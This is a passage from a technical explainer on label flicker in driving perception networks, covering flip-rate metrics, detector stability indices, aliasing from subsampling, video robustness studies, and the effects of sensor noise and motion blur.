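These differences can cause label changes even if every network applies its own labeling rules correctly. Suppose a car combines a camera detector trained on Cityscapes with a lidar detector trained to label wheelchair users as pedestrians. The car then labels the same person a "rider" whenever the camera has priority and a "pedestrian" whenever the lidar does. None of the ten nuScenes classes is right for a wheelchair user, so a detector trained on them doesn't learn to favor any one class. It still has to output something, and the winning class depends on a chance resemblance to other objects. A larger margin for wheelchair users would require a class that includes them and enough examples to learn it.

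### Counting the changes

Mishra and colleagues calculate a flip rate for each tracked object, along with its counterpart, consistency, which is one minus the flip rate.

For example, three detectors might watch the same pedestrian for 20 frames, which makes 19 consecutive pairs.

| Labels over 20 frames | Changes | Flip rate | Consistency | Correct frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pedestrian, 2 bicycle, 5 pedestrian, 1 bicycle, 6 pedestrian | 4 | 4/19 = 21.1% | 78.9% | 85% |
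| 10 bicycle, 10 pedestrian | 1 | 1/19 = 5.3% | 94.7% | 50% |
| 20 bicycle | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The formula compares each label only with the one before it, so the detector that always gives the same wrong label gets a perfect score. The detector that is right most often gets the worst score.

Missed detections also distort the flip rate and can make a system look more stable than it is. If the first detector had found nothing in frame 14, instead of a bicycle, the observations on either side would both be "pedestrian". Two of the four changes would disappear, and if the count skips the gap, the flip rate would fall by almost half, to 2 in 18, or 11.1%.

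The method of averaging can matter even more. Mishra and colleagues calculate each track's consistency and then average over tracks, so a short track counts as much as a long one. A track of 5 observations with one change has a flip rate of 25%, and a track of 101 observations with one change has a rate of 1%. The average of these rates is 13%, but pooling all the pairs of consecutive observations gives 1.9%. The study leaves out tracks with fewer than five observations, which removes brief false detections but may also remove real objects that the tracker kept losing.

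A flip rate also depends on the time between observations, so two published rates are comparable only if their intervals match. In the model above, if the correlation falls by the same factor with every frame, a value of 0.9 after a tenth of a second becomes 0.59 after half a second. For a tied object, the flip rate then rises from 14% to 30%, but the number of recorded changes falls from 1.4 to 0.6 a second because a label that changes and changes back between two observations is not counted.

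Researchers often leave these measures out, even when trying to stabilise labels. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) combines a classifier's predictions along each animal's track, but evaluates the results frame by frame using accuracy and F1, a score that combines missed and false identifications. The paper acknowledges that these scores don't directly measure label flicker, and leaves measuring the flip rate and the accuracy of whole tracks to future work.

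### Flip rates in practice

Mishra and colleagues measured flip rates on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that costs 399 US dollars and is small enough for a car to carry. Their system finds traffic signs in video, tracks each one, and sorts it into one of 41 categories. It analyses every third frame and carries its labels over to the frames in between. They tested it on four recordings from Indian roads, with 50,732 frames annotated by hand.

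The full system, which locks a label once enough evidence supports it, had a flip rate of 0.69%. Without locking, the rate was 2.23%. At 30 frames a second, the camera speed in the team's later road test, each sign's label would change about every 5 seconds with locking and every 1.5 seconds without it. The team estimates that a sign is typically visible for two to three seconds.

Both figures probably understate how often the classifier's own decisions changed. Even without locking, the system took a majority vote over the last five classifications, which removes many single-frame errors. The study's definition of consistency also doesn't exclude carried-over labels, which can't differ from the ones before them. If the study counted these as observations, the rate of changes per new classification would be up to three times as high, or about 2% with locking and nearly 7% without.

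The study also tested a version that skipped the vote and locked a label as soon as the classifier was confident. It was more consistent than the version without locking (98.76% vs. 97.77%) but less accurate (62.6% vs. 65.2%), because some of the labels it locked were wrong.

These results come from recorded video that the team replayed on the board. The team also drove 26 kilometres with the system running live, but reported speed and temperature from that drive, not label changes. Traffic signs are flat, rigid and designed to be easy to tell apart, so the rates can't simply be applied to pedestrians.

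*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026), a drone study, reports far higher figures using a different unit of measurement. Its model assigns one of eight classes to every pixel, and across five scenes an average of 30.25% of pixels changed class between consecutive sampled frames.

Camera motion explained only about 13% of this flicker. The drone was moving, so the same pixel showed a different spot on the ground in each frame. Jamwal corrected for this by using depth maps and the recorded camera positions to match each pixel with the same physical spot in the next frame. The flicker was still 26.24% over 1.19 million matched pixels. Errors in the depth maps or camera positions could account for some of the rest, particularly along the borders between classes, but they would have to be very large to explain most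 of it.

The 26% isn't comparable to the 0.69% for traffic signs. Jamwal's model labelled each frame without using earlier ones, and most of the pixels showed buildings, roads and vegetation. A pixel that flickers at the edge of a tree is a very different error from a pedestrian relabelled as a bicycle. The amount of flicker also varied greatly between scenes. In one scene, the same model changed the labels of only 15.73% of the pixels, even before the correction for camera motion.

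Jamwal also found that sparse data can look stable. He divided the scenes into cubes 20 centimetres wide and measured how well the labels in each cube agreed over time. The average agreement was 0.957 out of 1, but each cube appeared in only 1.51 frames on average. At least about half of the cubes therefore appeared only once, and a single label always agrees with itself. Short tracks could inflate a vehicle's stability score in the same way, so a stability score needs to come with the number of observations per object.

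### Stability measures for 3D detectors

Detectors for automated driving usually output 3D boxes, whose position, size and direction can fluctuate along with the scores. Some newer systems use an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts what fills each one. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) introduces a measure that adds up the changes between consecutive frames, with separate scores for moving and static objects. Without separate scores, the static surroundings that fill most of a street scene would hide instability in the few cubes that contain a pedestrian.

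For detectors that output boxes, Wang and colleagues introduced the Stability Index in 2024. It compares two detections of the same annotated object, half a second apart. The calculation first removes the object's real movement by transferring both predicted boxes to a common reference box. It then gives four scores between 0 and 1:

- Position, size and heading each get a score based on overlap, the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The heading score is zero if the direction changes by 45 degrees or more.
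- Confidence gets one minus the change in the confidence score, after division by the range that nearly all of the detector's scores fall into.

The index is the confidence score multiplied by the average of the other three. If the detector misses the object at either moment, the index for that pair is zero.

If the position error of a box shifts by 20 centimetres between the two moments, a pedestrian whose box is 80 centimetres long in the direction of the shift gets a position score of 0.6 / (1.6 − 0.6) = 0.60. For a car 4.5 metres long, the same shift gives 4.3 / (9.0 − 4.3) = 0.91. If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the detector's usual range is 0.9, the confidence score is 0.78 for both. With size and heading unchanged, the index is 0.67 for the pedestrian and 0.76 for the car. The same error therefore lowers the index more for a small object, so part of any gap in the index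 between pedestrians and cars reflects their size.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on Waymo's public dataset. The index, out of 100, ranged from 80.5 to 84.9 for vehicles, 62.0 to 74.7 for pedestrians and 66.1 to 76.5 for cyclists. Object size can't explain all of this difference, because the confidence score doesn't depend on the bounding box. CenterPoint's confidence score was 89.0 for vehicles, 85.7 for pedestrians and 80.3 for cyclists, which means its confidence varied most for cyclists.

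The team's results suggest that more accurate detectors tend to be more stable, although the team concludes that accuracy and stability have no evident correlation. Across the 11 detectors, the correlation between accuracy and the stability index is about 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians. One of the few exceptions is TransFusion, which adds camera images to lidar. It was the most accurate detector for vehicles but only seventh in stability.

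A training experiment gives better evidence that stability can improve while accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues trained CenterPoint further with a penalty for making different errors on the same object at two different moments. With the longest interval between the two moments, the stability index for pedestrians rose from 68.4 to 73.1, while accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8. The same amount of extra training without the penalty changed neither figure by more than 0.1. For cyclists, the stability index rose by less than one point. Engineers who look only at accuracy would reject this change, although a tracker might work better with the steadier output.

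The Stability Index shows how much a detector's certainty about a real pedestrian varies within half a second, which a flip rate misses while the label stays the same. But the index has no term for the class label. If the evaluation matches only detections of the annotated class, a pedestrian labelled "bicycle" for one frame gets an index of zero, the same as a pedestrian the detector missed. If it matches detections of any class, the change may barely affect the index, since the box can stay in place and the winning score can stay as high. To find relabelling, an evaluation would have to record the label and the margin alongside the index.

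## Why almost identical frames get different scores

The model of nearly tied classes assumes that the gap between two scores fluctuates from frame to frame, without explaining why. Some of the fluctuation comes from real changes in the image, such as camera noise and blur. But many networks also change their scores when an image shifts by just one pixel, and objects on the road move across the image all the time. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 50 metres away who walks 15 centimetres sideways between two frames moves six pixels in the image.

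### How subsampling makes position matter

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. If the image moves three pixels to the right, the layer produces the same values three positions further right. Many networks average the last convolutional layer's output over all positions, a step called global average pooling, before they compute the class scores. An average doesn't depend on the order of the values, so a network that uses only these operations gives a shifted image exactly the same scores, apart from effects at the image border.

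Subsampling breaks this. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) illustrates the problem using a filter that responds only when a feature, such as the edge of a wheel, lies exactly at its centre. Suppose the map is a single row of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and the network subsamples with a stride of two, keeping only the even positions.

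| Feature at position | Full map | Values the network keeps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

When the feature moves from position 4 to position 5, the later layers receive no signal from it. The signal returns at position 6. Real filters also respond, more weakly, to a feature that is slightly off centre, so the network loses only part of the response. How much the class scores change depends on how many features are affected.

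The effect grows with each subsampling step. After five steps with a stride of two, only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically are sure to leave the output unchanged, which is one in 1,024 possible shifts. For InceptionResNetV2, a deep network from 2016, Azulay and Weiss put the figure at one in 3,600.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured how each layer of a VGG network responds when the image shifts. Up to the first subsampling step, the internal maps moved with the image. After it, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that number. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same pattern in VGG networks that end in global average pooling. Their accuracy peaks when the shift is a multiple of the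 stride and dips in between.

### The sampling condition

Subsampling does no harm if the map contains no fine detail. According to the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, regular samples capture a signal completely only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. For a network that keeps every second position, no pattern in the map may repeat more often than once every four positions. The single peak in the table contains much finer detail than that. Detail too fine for the sampling frequency appears in the samples as a false coarse pattern, which is called aliasing. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

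If the condition holds, the values that the network kept are enough to calculate the ones it dropped:

r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · B(x − xᵢ)

Here r(x) is the filter's response at position x, the xᵢ are the positions that the network kept, and B is a fixed curve that interpolates between them. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is a constant, because B adds up to the same total wherever its centre lies. The sum on the left covers every position, so it stays the same when the image shifts. The sum over the kept positions is a fixed fraction of it and must stay the same too. Global pooling therefore gives a stable result. If the map contains finer detail, the first equation fails, and the pooled value can depend on which positions the network happened to keep. In the table it alternates between 1 and 0.

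Lidar detectors that sort laser points into cells probably have a similar problem. Autoware's cells are 32 centimetres wide, so a person who walks 15 centimetres between frames moves about half a cell, and some of the laser points land in different cells. The experiments below don't test this, because they all use camera images.

### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and tested six networks that other teams had already trained. For each photograph they made two images that look identical to a person, using four different methods:

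- Crop: they cut a random square out of the photograph, scaled it to the size the network expects (usually 224 by 224 pixels), and then moved the square by one pixel.
- Black background: they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- Filled background: they did the same, but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
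- Resizing: they left the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel.

In the worst cases, the label changed for about 30% of the photographs. The crop method caused far fewer changes than the black background. One version of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed its label for 29% of photographs on a black background and 14% of crops. Another version changed its label for 20% and 6%.

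To check that the label changes weren't all near-ties, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. With crops, the average change was 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the network, and on a black background it was 0.03 to 0.09. A change of this size can alter the label only if the top two classes were already close, so most label changes needed either a small margin or an unusually large jump. The percentages don't carry over to pedestrians, because ImageNet has many classes that closely resemble one another, such as dog breeds, while a road detector has perhaps ten classes.

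The effect of a shift depends on where subsampling occurs in the network, as the theory predicts. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate was higher for deeper layers. They also trained a network without any subsampling on 32-by-32-pixel images. Its output didn't change at all under shifts, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. This design takes too much computing power for larger images.

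The crop method causes fewer changes because networks train on random crops of each photograph, so they learn to give the same answer when the crop moves. But they learn this only for images that resemble the training set. Nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre, so a network gets little practice with a terrier in the distance. Azulay and Weiss ranked photographs by their similarity to the ten closest training images. The labels of the most typical photographs almost never changed, but the rate of change for the least typical approached 30%, even with the crop method.

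Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) object in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* that small photographs on a black background differ greatly from anything in the training data. This is a fair criticism of the 30% figure as a description of everyday images, but the figure still holds for unusual ones. On the road, these might include images of wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. Their scores could then be close together and vary unusually widely between almost identical frames, though neither study tested this.

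### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers usually prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they sample it, which removes detail too fine for the samples to capture. Zhang added this blurring step to existing networks. Many of these networks shrink their maps by max-pooling, which takes the larger of two neighbouring values and then keeps every second result.

In a row of values 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 that wraps around at its ends, taking the larger of each neighbouring pair gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The network then keeps only the values at even positions. If the image shifts by one pixel, it keeps the values that were at the odd positions instead. Before the network discards any values, Zhang's blur replaces each one with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

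| | Kept values, original image | Kept values, shifted image |
|---|---|---|
| Without blur | 0, 1, 0, 1 (sum 2) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (sum 4) |
| With blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (sum 3) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (sum 3) |

With the blur, the two sums match. In practice the gain was modest. On ImageNet, ResNet50 gave both images in a shifted pair the same label 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, depending on the strength of the blur. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information. Zhang also tested short clips made from single photographs with small artificial changes such as noise, tilt or snow. The blur lowered the flip rate from 7.9% to 6.9%, so most of the label changes remained.

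Differences remain after the blur because, between its filters, the network applies a step called ReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single peak that moves by one position. Blurring and subsampling produce 0, 4, 4, 0 in one case and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the other. Both rows add up to 8. If the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the first row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the second becomes 0, 6, 0, 0, so the totals are no longer equal.

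More blur can't solve this. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) points out that even a perfect blur leaves the two rows slightly different, so a threshold can still affect them differently. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's improved networks with small photographs on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time, and 20% of the time for atypical images.

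Chaman and Dokmanić propose choosing which positions to keep instead of always keeping the even ones. With a stride of two, an image has four possible sets of positions, and their method keeps the set with the strongest values. In the first table, it would keep the odd positions when the feature is at position 5. A shifted image contains the same four sets in a different order, so the method selects the same set and the later layers receive the same values. This gave identical labels for 100% of shifted images, but only when the pixels that left on one side came back in on the other. When a real camera turns, a new strip of the scene enters the picture. Small differences at the border then spread through the layers and can change the output even without subsampling.

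### Larger and newer models

Larger training sets might teach a network to ignore small shifts without any special design. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this idea on OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on very large image collections, and on several convolutional networks, including AFC, whose design prevents aliasing. To imitate a slight turn of the camera, they cropped a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel image, then shifted the crop window by one pixel, so one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered.

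They checked separately whether the label changed and whether the model's internal representation changed. The representation is a list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers from which the model derives the label. Shifman and Weiss counted it as changed if the shifted image had a different closest match among 1,300 photographs of the same class. These are the percentages of images that changed, for a random one-pixel shift and for the most harmful one:

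| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Representation, random shift | Representation, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

According to the paper's summary, a one-pixel shift can significantly change the output for about 40% of images. That figure is for the representation under the worst shift. Under a random shift, which is closer to ordinary movement, DINOv2's label changed for only 2.4% of images. The test for the representation is also strict, because many of the 1,300 photographs of the same class match almost equally well, and a tiny change can reorder them. The 40% figure matters mainly to engineers who build a detector on such a model, since the detector receives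 the representation and not the label.

Design improved stability more than scale did. OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than those of the much older ResNet50. AFC was the most stable model by every measure, but it was less accurate than DINOv2 (74.9% vs. 84.1%).

Shifman and Weiss also found a fix that requires no retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula, and the model classifies only the highest-scoring crop. A shifted image contains nearly all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label 2.4% of the time without the method and 0.5% with it, but accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The method suits a photograph that needs a single label, but a road detector has to search the whole image, so it can't just pick one crop.

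### Evidence from video

Moving a photograph by one pixel is an artificial test, because objects in a real video also turn, change size and pass through different light. Gu and colleagues therefore took 56,209 frames from YouTube videos and compared each with the five frames before and after it, at 15 frames a second. They tested 12 network designs, each trained in two ways, and checked whether a network that labelled a frame correctly also labelled its neighbours correctly. Shankar and colleagues summarise the result as an accuracy loss of about 3% for the best networks, for frames up to 0.3 seconds apart.

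Of the 24 networks, those that coped well with small shifts of the crop also coped well with video (correlation 0.97). This suggests that pixel shifts are a reasonable substitute when no suitable video is available, but not that they cause the failures in video. The correlation with changes in colour saturation was almost as high, at 0.96, and the more accurate networks tended to do better on all three tests.

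Gu and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the neighbouring frames looked alike, so some of the 3% could come from fast movement. Shankar and colleagues had four people review 71,660 pairs of frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. The reviewers kept about 81% of the pairs, discarding those in which, for example, the object had moved a lot or the background or blur had changed significantly. This left 3,139 sets of similar frames, each from a different video and most with about 20 frames.

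The scoring was also stricter because it used the worst frame in each set. Compared with accuracy on the central frame alone, the networks lost a median of 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube-BB. The YouTube-BB figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where only two networks lost less than 10 points and most lost 14 or more.

The study scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The calculation goes through the boxes of one class from highest to lowest confidence and records the precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, each time a box matches another real object. If an image contains two pedestrians and the detector's three boxes, ranked by confidence, are right, wrong and right, precision is 1/1 at the first pedestrian and 2/3 at the second,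 so the average precision is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean over all classes, often multiplied by 100.

The three detectors lost 12.5, 14.0 and 15.7 points of mAP on their worst frames, partly because the boxes themselves were unstable.

The two studies' results differ mainly because Gu and colleagues measured how often a network gets one particular neighbouring frame wrong, whereas Shankar and colleagues measured how often it gets at least one of about 20 wrong. If each of 20 frames had an independent 3% chance of an error, 46% of sets would contain at least one. The best network on YouTube-BB lost 8.2 points of accuracy. The studies used different networks and partly different frames, but the gap between 46% and 8% is large enough to suggest that errors cluster, with many bad frames in a few videos and none in most.

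Worst-frame scoring exaggerates how often a label is wrong, because a set of 20 frames gets the same score whether one frame is bad or all 20 are. The loss in accuracy also grows with the number of frames in a set. Each network is scored on its own worst frames, and when Shankar and colleagues used the same hard frames for every network, the loss was smaller but still substantial. The stricter score is still relevant because a single bad frame can do real damage in a system like the one in Tempe.

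Neither study measured a flip rate, but Gu and colleagues' result allows a rough estimate. If a network labels 88% of frames correctly, and gets the neighbouring frame wrong in 3% of those cases, then 2.6% of all pairs change from right to wrong. Neighbouring frames are equally hard on average, so about as many pairs change from wrong to right. At least 5% of pairs up to 0.3 seconds apart would therefore contain a label change, and changes from one wrong label to another would add to this.

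Video compression leaves small flaws that differ from frame to frame, which could also explain some of the errors. Shankar and colleagues tested this with networks trained on images with added noise, blur or JPEG compression. If such flaws were the main cause, these networks should have lost less accuracy on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet50. They lost slightly more on ImageNet-Vid (15.6 points vs. 15.0) and clearly more on YouTube-BB (16.6 vs. 13.2).

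This is only indirect evidence against the compression explanation, because JPEG flaws differ from those of video formats. In a more direct test, the team left out the frames that a video file stores only as changes from earlier frames, and the loss fell from 14.6 to 10.2 points. However, having fewer frames from which to pick the worst reduces the loss by itself, and only 415 of the 1,109 ImageNet-Vid sets remained. Compression probably isn't the main cause, but it may contribute.

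### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The video studies date from 2019, and most of the networks they tested are no longer in common use. Many current systems use transformers, which first cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. A transformer can therefore do in one step the subsampling that a convolutional network spreads over several layers.

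Michaeli and Soudry modified a transformer called XCiT so that it blurs properly and avoids the operations that make position matter. After a random shift, the ordinary small model kept its label for 91.4% of ImageNet images and the modified one for 99.5%, with almost the same accuracy. They also adapted Chaman and Dokmanić's method to XCiT. That version kept its label for every image under whole-pixel shifts but for only 94.0% under half-pixel shifts. The half-pixel figure is more relevant because objects on the road rarely move by a whole number of pixels. In all these tests, pixels shifted off one edge re-entered on the opposite edge, and the shifts weren't limited to one pixel, so the results are not closely comparable with Shifman and Weiss's percentages.

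In a more realistic test that moved the crop by up to six pixels, the new version again did best, and a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy. But when the team simulated shifts of less than a pixel, the plain transformer did better than the more elaborate ordinary ones, so transformers aren't always more fragile. The new version took 487 hours to train instead of 69, which may explain why such stable designs remain rare.

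In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) tested models that assign a class to every pixel in a street scene. Ercan ran each model four times per image, with the patch grid in a different position each time, and averaged the results. This improved the Cityscapes score of a DINOv3 model trained on video-game streets from 51.9 to 52.8, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale up to 100. In a related test, the time per image rose from 21 to 88 milliseconds, which would use up most of the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames a second.

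A gain of less than one point suggests that the position of the grid has little effect on average accuracy, but individual labels can still change. If one grid position gives the right class for a pixel and the wrong class for its neighbour, and the next position does the reverse, both labels change while accuracy stays the same.

*ContextShift* (2026) tested how detectors respond when objects move within the image or change in size or orientation. These changes are much larger than one pixel. Moving the objects, the mildest change, reduced detections by 9.3%. Shrinking them increased missed objects by 106%. False alarms changed little in comparison. A detection with the wrong label normally counts as both a missed object and a false alarm, so these detectors seem to have lost objects far more often than they relabelled them.

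The 2026 studies that count label changes over time, such as Mishra and colleagues' study of traffic signs and Jamwal's study of drone footage, don't separate the effect of subsampling from other causes. None of them repeats the human-checked frame comparison with current detectors or measures how often a small movement changes a pedestrian's label.

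## What darkness and movement do to the scores

The pixel-shift experiments used finished photographs, so the only differences between two images were the ones the researchers introduced. A real camera never records the same image twice, even when nothing in front of it moves. In the dark or during fast movement, the differences can become large enough to change which class scores highest.

### Photon noise

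A camera pixel counts photons, the particles of light, while the shutter is open. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count varies from frame to frame even under constant light. If the average count is *N*, individual counts typically vary by about √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average count divided by this variation, or *N*/√*N* = √*N*. With 100 photons the ratio is 10, and with 10,000 it is 100.

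The camera's electronics add noise of their own when they read the pixel, and this part doesn't shrink in the dark. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, simulated a camera whose pixels hold at most 10,000 detected photons and have a readout noise equivalent to 5 photons. For such a camera, the ratio is

*N* / √(*N* + 5²)

The table applies this formula to a surface bright enough to just fill the pixel by day, and to a dark coat that reflects 2% as much light. Each stop of darkening halves the light.

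| Darkening | Bright surface: photons | Bright surface: ratio | Dark coat: photons | Dark coat: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 13 |
| 4 stops | 625 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 stops | 78 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

After seven stops, the random variation in the coat's pixels is more than three times as large as the signal from the coat. A network can recover some of the signal because its filters combine neighbouring pixels, and averaging nine pixels triples the signal-to-noise ratio. This works for a large area such as a torso, but not for a bicycle frame one or two pixels wide. Noise can therefore hide the details that distinguish two classes while leaving the rough outline of a person visible.

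Photon noise is also new in every frame, which makes label changes more frequent. In the earlier model of nearly tied classes, a lead of two standard deviations for the right class and a correlation of 0.9 between frames give a 1.9% chance of a label change per frame, or one change about every 5.3 seconds at 10 frames a second. If darkness adds independent noise with as much variance as the gap between the scores already had, the lead shrinks to 1.4 standard deviations, the correlation falls to 0.45, and the chance rises to 11.6%, or one change about every 0.9 seconds. The amount of added noise is invented, but it shows that a moderate increase can make label changes about six times as frequent while the right class still wins in 92% of frames.

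### Long exposure or high gain

A camera can brighten a dark image by keeping the shutter open longer, which collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. It can also raise the gain, which amplifies the noise along with the signal and collects no extra photons, so the image gets brighter but hardly any clearer. As *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) explains, a wider lens opening also lets in more light, but then less of the scene is in focus.

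In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person crossing the road 20 metres away at 1.4 metres a second moves 1,000 × 1.4 / 20 = 70 pixels a second. If the shutter stays open for 1/30 of a second, the person's movement causes 2.3 pixels of blur. The camera's own movement can cause more. A car that takes nine seconds over a right-angle turn rotates at 10 degrees a second, which blurs the whole scene by almost six pixels in the same exposure time. Driving straight ahead also blurs objects to the side of the camera's line of travel.

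| Movement during a 1/30-second exposure | Smear at 20 m | Smear at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks across at 1.4 m/s | 2.3 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| Camera turns at 10° a second | 5.8 pixels | 5.8 pixels |
| Car drives at 20 m/s; person stands 3 m to the side | 5.0 pixels | 1.3 pixels |

A leg 15 centimetres wide covers 7.5 pixels at 20 metres and fewer than four at 40 metres. Blur from the person's walking shrinks in proportion, so it stays at about a third of the leg's width. Blur from a turning camera covers the same number of pixels at any distance, so it degrades the image of distant people most. At 20 metres, an upright bicycle tube 3 centimetres thick covers 1.5 pixels, and a sideways blur of 5.8 pixels would leave it with about a quarter of its contrast.

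A shutter time of 1/240 of a second would cut all these smears to an eighth. It would also cut the photon count to an eighth, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 would fall to 3.5, even without readout noise.

A small camera may have no exposure setting that avoids both blur and noise. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) combined a photon model with recordings of wearers' head movements. In a bright office (500 lux), more than half of the images would be blurred or have a signal-to-noise ratio below 10. In a typical family room (50 lux), noise or blur would severely degrade almost all of them. A car's camera can have a larger lens and sits on a steadier mount, but a lit street is usually darker than a family room.

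The camera settings that work best for a detector may not be the ones that look best to people. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed 1,000 test images under six lighting conditions with 27 combinations of gain, shutter time and lens opening, plus five automatic exposures each. Their method takes several shots of the same scene and keeps the one for which the network is most confident. It raised accuracy by up to 47.58% over other methods, but the study didn't measure how steady the labels were. Choosing a shot also takes 0.16 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds each frame lasts at ten frames a second. *JOCA* (2025), a simulation study, trained the camera's controls together with an object detector. The trained controls lowered the gain in noisy scenes and shortened the exposure in blurrier ones.

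### Lighting that changes between frames

At night, a pedestrian's appearance can change within a few frames as the headlights reach them. Dipped headlights point downward, so they light the legs before the head and shoulders, and the detector gets an image of a partly hidden person, then a moment later a whole one. An oncoming car's headlights can have the opposite effect. They brighten the image, so the camera shortens its exposure or lowers its gain, and a pedestrian next to the glare becomes darker although the light on them hasn't changed.

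Automatic exposure also takes time to adapt. In a rendered drive out of a tunnel, Feng and Zhou gave the exposure control a time constant of half a second. As the bright exit filled the view, 35% of the pixels saturated at their maximum value and lost all detail, and the camera took about 0.4 seconds to recover. At the worst moment, the camera detector found none of the three labelled vehicles in view. *JOCA* also simulated abrupt changes between day and night. Its learned controls used moderate settings that kept the image from saturating when the scene suddenly brightened.

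Small exposure changes can alter what a detector finds even when the scene is still. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, filmed stationary model people and cars and counted the objects that the detector YOLOv5 found in each frame. With compressed video and fluorescent light, the count changed between consecutive frames by up to 17.4% of the objects present. The maximum was 13.0% without compression, and 8.7% without compression and with a flicker-free lamp. These percentages fit a scene with 23 objects, which would make the largest changes four, three and two objects.

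Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining fluctuation to automatic exposure and gain. When they lowered the camera's exposure limit from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second, the largest jump fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. But they couldn't read each frame's exposure, and they didn't separate its effect from that of photon noise, which changes the image even at a fixed exposure. The largest jump also depends on a single pair of frames. The study counted correct detections, so it doesn't show whether the lost objects went undetected or received another label.

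Short exposures also make an image's brightness less consistent under flickering lamps. Fluorescent lamps on a 60-hertz supply flicker 120 times a second. An exposure of 1/30 of a second covers four full cycles, which evens out the flicker, but one of 1/1,000 covers only about an eighth of a cycle, so the brightness depends on when the shutter opens. Street lamps that flicker would cause the same problem for a car's camera.

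### Three kinds of unusual motion

When people say that "unusual motion" confused a detector, they can mean blur, an unfamiliar posture, or movement that contradicts the system's predictions. Of these, only blur and posture can affect the scores of a detector that classifies each frame separately, because it doesn't compare frames to detect movement. Apart from the blur, a person running looks the same in a single frame as a person posing as a runner.

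Blur can make detection unsteady from moment to moment. *LOVON* (2025) reports that while a legged robot ran, its detector missed the target in many frames although the target stayed in view, and the detector's confidence fluctuated strongly. The developers replaced badly blurred frames with the last sharp one and averaged the confidence over time, which increased the share of usable frames by 25%. The figures cited here cover confidence and missed objects, not changes of class.

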